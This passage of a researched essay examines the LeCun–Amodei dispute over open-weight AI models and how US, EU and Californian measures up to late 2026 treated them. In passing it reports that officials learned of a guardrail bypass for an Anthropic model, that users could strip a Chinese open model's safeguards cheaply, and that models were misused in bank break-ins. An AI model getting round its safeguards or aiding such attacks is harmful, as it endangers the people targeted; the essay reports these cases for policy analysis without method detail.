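LeCun himself has offered another explanation. In October 2026 he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", and that telling people AI could kill them was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In the November thread he said that effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, "basically owns Anthropic", and called it "a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself". Amodei denies being an adherent. If he is deluded or belongs to a messianic cult, he presumably believes his own warnings. He could be sincere and also enjoy being in control, but then LeCun's complaint is mostly that Amodei is wrong, and much less that he is cynical.

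Amodei had stated his position on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026, after the company did not sign an industry letter supporting open-weight models (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp*). "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called such models a public good as long as they have no dangerous capabilities. He said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or hostile armies.

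He also supports ending US sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cracking down on smuggling. He wants the United States to act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model, because distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release.

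### Whether mandatory testing would amount to a ban

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) was unconvinced by Anthropic's claim. The rest of his headline reads "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good", and he pointed out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, similarly says Amodei wants rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply, which would shut out start-ups and open models (Fortune, 2026).

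Testing could in effect ban open models without mentioning openness. Suppose two equally capable models could both help someone make a biological weapon. One is closed, and its developer adds a filter that blocks such questions and employs people to watch for attempts to get round it. The tester may reasonably pass this model. The developer of the open model can add the same filter, but the tester has to assume that users will remove it. The open model therefore fails, although both developers followed the same rule and took the same care.

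If the test is accurate, though, it has rightly stopped a model that would have helped people make biological weapons. LeCun would have to argue that the danger is exaggerated, which he does, or that the testers would be biased towards the large companies. Amodei answers that governments should not decide in advance whether open models are riskier. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer. If developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights altogether, safety would not depend on a filter that users could remove.

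Much would depend on where governments set the threshold. Amodei is encouraged by proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Project Tapestry hopes to finish a small model by the end of 2026, which would presumably be exempt, but it aims to compete with the best models from mid-2027, and then it would face the tests. If the threshold stayed at a fixed level of capability, more and more open models would cross it as they improved. If it rose with the leading models, most open models would stay exempt, including some with abilities that had seemed too dangerous a few years earlier.

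The other two measures would also affect open models. Amodei says that many of the companies behind large-scale distillation release their models with open weights, so stopping the distillation would leave the public with weaker open models, whatever the purpose. Still, LeCun's claim that Amodei wants open models "made illegal" goes beyond Amodei's proposal, which would forbid only models that fail a test. Opponents of regulation can also overestimate the threat to openness. In *AI #179 Part 2*, an August 2026 newsletter, Zvi complained that critics accused one bill of "killing open source" even after hearing that in practice it restricted only the closed laboratories.

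### What motives can settle

Closed laboratories do stand to gain from limits on open models. As Faisal points out, every business that adopts an open model is one fewer customer for Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic also has new shareholders to satisfy because it went public in November 2026, raising $81 billion.

Meta had its own commercial reasons to give Llama away while LeCun worked there. The Decoder suggested in 2023 that the company might want Llama to become a standard foundation for other people's software, as Google's Android is for phones, and then earn money from additional services. Some of the companies that defended open models in 2026 made such models or sold hardware to the businesses that used them, and they worried that restrictions would hurt them, according to reporting quoted by Techdirt. Academics have a stake too. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*,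 calls open models "a lifeline for academic research (including mine!)".

LeCun has kept his views since leaving Meta, just as Hinton kept his after leaving Google. This suggests that both men believe what they say, though it isn't evidence of which one is right.

LeCun often infers that AI companies' alarm is false because they stand to gain from it, but they would have the same motive if the alarm were justified. A company that sells flood insurance profits when people fear floods, whether or not a flood is coming. The companies' interest is a reason to give their warnings less weight. If Amodei would call open models dangerous whether or not they were, his saying so is no evidence either way, and people should look at tests of what the models can do. The same applies to Meta's reassurances.

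Companies' motives matter more when they propose particular rules. A company that helps write a safety test knows which tests its own models can pass and has a strong incentive to suggest those. Legislators could therefore agree with Amodei about the danger and still be wise to have someone else draft the law.

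## What has happened to open models since the warnings

LeCun feared that alarm about extinction would get open-source AI "regulated out of existence". By December 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union had banned developers from publishing model weights, and anyone could download models that nearly matched the best closed ones. The table lists the main measures American and European authorities had taken or considered by then. Extinction is not a stated reason for any of them, but three deal with loss of control, which many people who warn of extinction think would lead to it.

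| Measure | Did it restrict open models? | Was extinction a stated reason? | Did it take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order (October 2023) | No, but it led to a study of them | No: misuse, loss of control | Yes, until January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Partly: extra duties for the largest models, open or closed | No: many risks, including loss of control | Yes, in stages |
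| US Commerce Department report (July 2024) | No | No | Advice only |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Indirectly, for the costliest models | No: mass casualties, major damage | No, the governor vetoed it |
| US export rule on model weights (January 2025) | No, closed models only | No: national security | No, withdrawn in May 2025 |
| US AI Action Plan (July 2025) | No, it encouraged them | No | Yes, as policy |
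| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | No, disclosure rules for all large developers | No: catastrophes, including loss of control | Yes |
| President Trump's executive order (June 2026) | No | No: cybersecurity | Yes, as a voluntary scheme |
| Export directive to Anthropic (June 2026) | No, two closed models | No: national security | Yes, for 18 days |
| Limits on Chinese open models (considered 2025–26) | They would have | No: China, cybersecurity | No |
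| Senate draft on blocking unsafe models (September 2026) | Unclear | No: catastrophic risks | No |
| Bill promoting US open models (September 2026) | No | No: competition with China | No |
| House chairmen's report (November 2026) | It would bar Chinese ones from some uses | No: China, cyberattacks | Recommendations only |

### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

President Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, the day after Tegmark challenged LeCun on X. It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. A few days later LeCun signed an open letter to Biden organised by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories feared that the order defined risky models too broadly and would leave small companies and open-source developers with requirements only the largest firms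 could afford to meet.

Biden's executive order on AI left the question of open weights to the Commerce Department, which reported in July 2024. Its officials assessed how much danger open weights added beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. They concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions, though future evidence might, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The administration took the warnings about AI seriously but still left open models unrestricted. In its last full week, it put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempted published ones. Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His officials later withdrew the export rule before companies had to comply.

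The European Union went further. Its AI Act exempts developers who publish general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from some of the required paperwork, but the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, even if they give the weights away. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times that threshold, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in July 2024. LeCun can fairly say that the kind of computation limit he opposed is now law in Europe, but it is still legal to publish a model that exceeds it.

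Europeans did lose access to some open models, but for a different reason. In September 2024, Meta released versions of Llama that could interpret images, under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly over privacy law and whether Meta could train on its users' posts.

California came closest to passing the kind of law LeCun feared. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. LeCun opposed it, saying that such regulation rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted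 by a few think tanks.

Legislators amended the bill so that a developer needed to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. Developers would no longer have had to recall copies that others had downloaded, which LeCun had warned was impossible. But they would still have had some responsibility for what other people did with modified copies, even though developers cannot monitor those copies. Llama 3.1 was trained with 38% of the computing power set as the bill's threshold, so the requirements would have applied to its successors instead.

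Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The bill is still LeCun's best evidence for premise 2, because an organisation that warns of extinction helped promote it, whatever the reasons stated in its text. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control, and developers of open models can meet this requirement about as easily as other developers.

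By July 2025, US federal policy favoured open weights. In that month's AI Action Plan, Trump's officials promised a "supportive environment" for open models and left the decision to release weights to developers. They hoped American open models would become the standard in business and research around the world.

### Two closed models go off the market

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. Under the order, a classified test of hacking ability determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licences.

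Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its two newest models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government gave no details of its concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass one model's guardrails, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

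LeCun had expected rules to hurt open models most. In this case the government could remove the models quickly because they were closed, whereas a similar order against an open model would have left every downloaded copy running. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases, since no company can yet build guardrails that resist every trick. That could still worry LeCun, because open models, whose guardrails users can remove, would do worst under such a standard.

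In August, officials took the opposite course by planning to leave open models out of the voluntary review, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Nothing in the framework is to count as a restriction on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition, which is close to how LeCun ranks the dangers.

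Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that open models could lose their exemption and face review if their abilities jump. Outsiders could not check the terms in October because the White House had still not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the gaps that month.

### Kimi K3 and the threat to Chinese open models

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), it beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps) at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July.

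American officials had already thought about restricting Chinese open models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist and drafted rules to keep their models out of American supply chains. Security agencies considered an official warning against the models, and the White House considered making companies that hosted them liable for any security breach. Officials who wanted to avoid regulation blocked all four ideas, but Kimi K3 revived them.

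This was the closest the US government came to restricting open models, and its motives were rivalry with China and fear of cyberattacks. The rivalry is partly about distillation. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of using millions of requests since late 2024 to extract the abilities of American models.

Companies that sell access to closed models could use these worries without mentioning extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security when they pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies came forward every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source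 models. That claim rests on one anonymous source, Amodei denies ever advocating a ban, and a specialist told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights as such. If the source is right, though, companies that stood to profit from restrictions had found a more persuasive argument than the one made by people sincerely worried about extinction.

The harm LeCun predicts could still happen. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so a ban aimed only at China would remove much of the competition that OpenAI and Anthropic face.

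Other companies fought back with an open letter on 24 July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. The signatories argued, as LeCun has, that open weights let outsiders find weaknesses and help defenders keep up with attackers, and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They conceded that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace, but did not mention extinction. They asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for more computing power for researchers and start-ups.

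Many of the signatories had money at stake. Replit, for example, builds its products on other companies' models and wants those models to be cheap, as Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. The protest worked for the time being. According to The Decoder's summary, the administration has dropped its plans for bans and is concentrating on making American models more competitive.

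China may restrict its open models too. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that Chinese authorities have talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If they impose such limits, the rest of the world could lose some of its best open models even if no Western government acts.

### Congress in the autumn of 2026

In September members of Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That month senators were also negotiating a draft bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. The bill would apply to the most capable models and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would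 let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, spoke of biological and nuclear threats. The negotiators had not published a text, so outsiders could not tell how the bill would treat open weights. The power to block releases would matter more to an American developer than to Moonshot, which could publish its weights from Beijing.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China made the strongest official case against particular open models in a joint report. Their chairmen wrote that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own. An American developer had found it comparable to Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The chairmen also described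 break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

These serious examples of misuse weaken LeCun's view that people greatly overstate the dangers of open weights. But the chairmen did not oppose open weights in general. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative as well as a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). On 2 December, a software trade group was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

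Fear of losing control could still affect open models later. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Their request is much closer to regulating research, which LeCun opposes, than anything in the table. If a slowdown applied only to closed laboratories, others might continue the research with good enough open models, so governments would have a reason to restrict those as well. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article in Just Security, proposes a partial restriction, under which every model, including open ones, would have to pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market.

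### Why companies stopped sharing their best models

Companies' own decisions have so far reduced the supply of open models more than any law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first of a new series of models, without releasing the weights. Meta signed the industry letter three months later. Zuckerberg still argued that superintelligence should be widely available, but people can use a model through an app without being able to download it.

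OpenAI became slightly more open in August 2025, when it released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, though it kept its best models closed. The House chairmen concluded that the United States had no open model that could compete at the price and performance customers wanted.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from alarm. Techstrong.it attributes the closing of American models to both commercial pressure and safety concerns. Zuckerberg gave safety as his reason, so LeCun could argue that the warnings had influenced even Meta. But a company that spends billions of dollars on a model also has an obvious reason to charge for it, and outsiders cannot tell which reason was decisive.

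### Effects on the public, investment and research

LeCun also claims more broadly that talk of doom is "incredibly destructive" for the public and the AI industry. This could be true even if no government ever restricted an open model.

Americans became more worried about AI in 2023. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% the following summer. In June 2025 the figure was 50%. The increase came during the months of the open letters, but millions of people also first used ChatGPT and read about cheating, deepfakes and lost jobs in those months, so it isn't possible to tell from Pew's figures how much each contributed.

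Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the common complaint that stories about AI causing extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They published the results in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

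The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them much more throughout. So LeCun is right that such stories can frighten people, but they do not seem to reduce other concerns. But the experiments measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of alarming news might have a different effect. Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether frightened people use AI less or want to ban open models.

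Alarm about AI shows little sign of having scared investors. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times as much as the year before, and $33.9 billion in 2024. Anthropic raised a large sum when it went public, despite its own warnings. Investors might have put in even more without the warnings, or the warnings might have attracted them by making the technology sound powerful.

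Researchers have not left the field in large numbers either. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 12,300 papers in 2023 and about 21,600 in 2025. These counts can't show how many talented students chose another subject because of the warnings, and nobody seems to have measured that, or estimated how many useful products companies delayed or abandoned for the same reason.

The damage to the industry from these warnings may turn out to be political. In his victory speech after the November 2026 midterm elections, Senator Jon Ossoff used the warnings against the companies that gave them. He attacked the "titans of Silicon Valley" who "dig bunkers for themselves" while warning that their own technology could cause human extinction, Nextgov reported.
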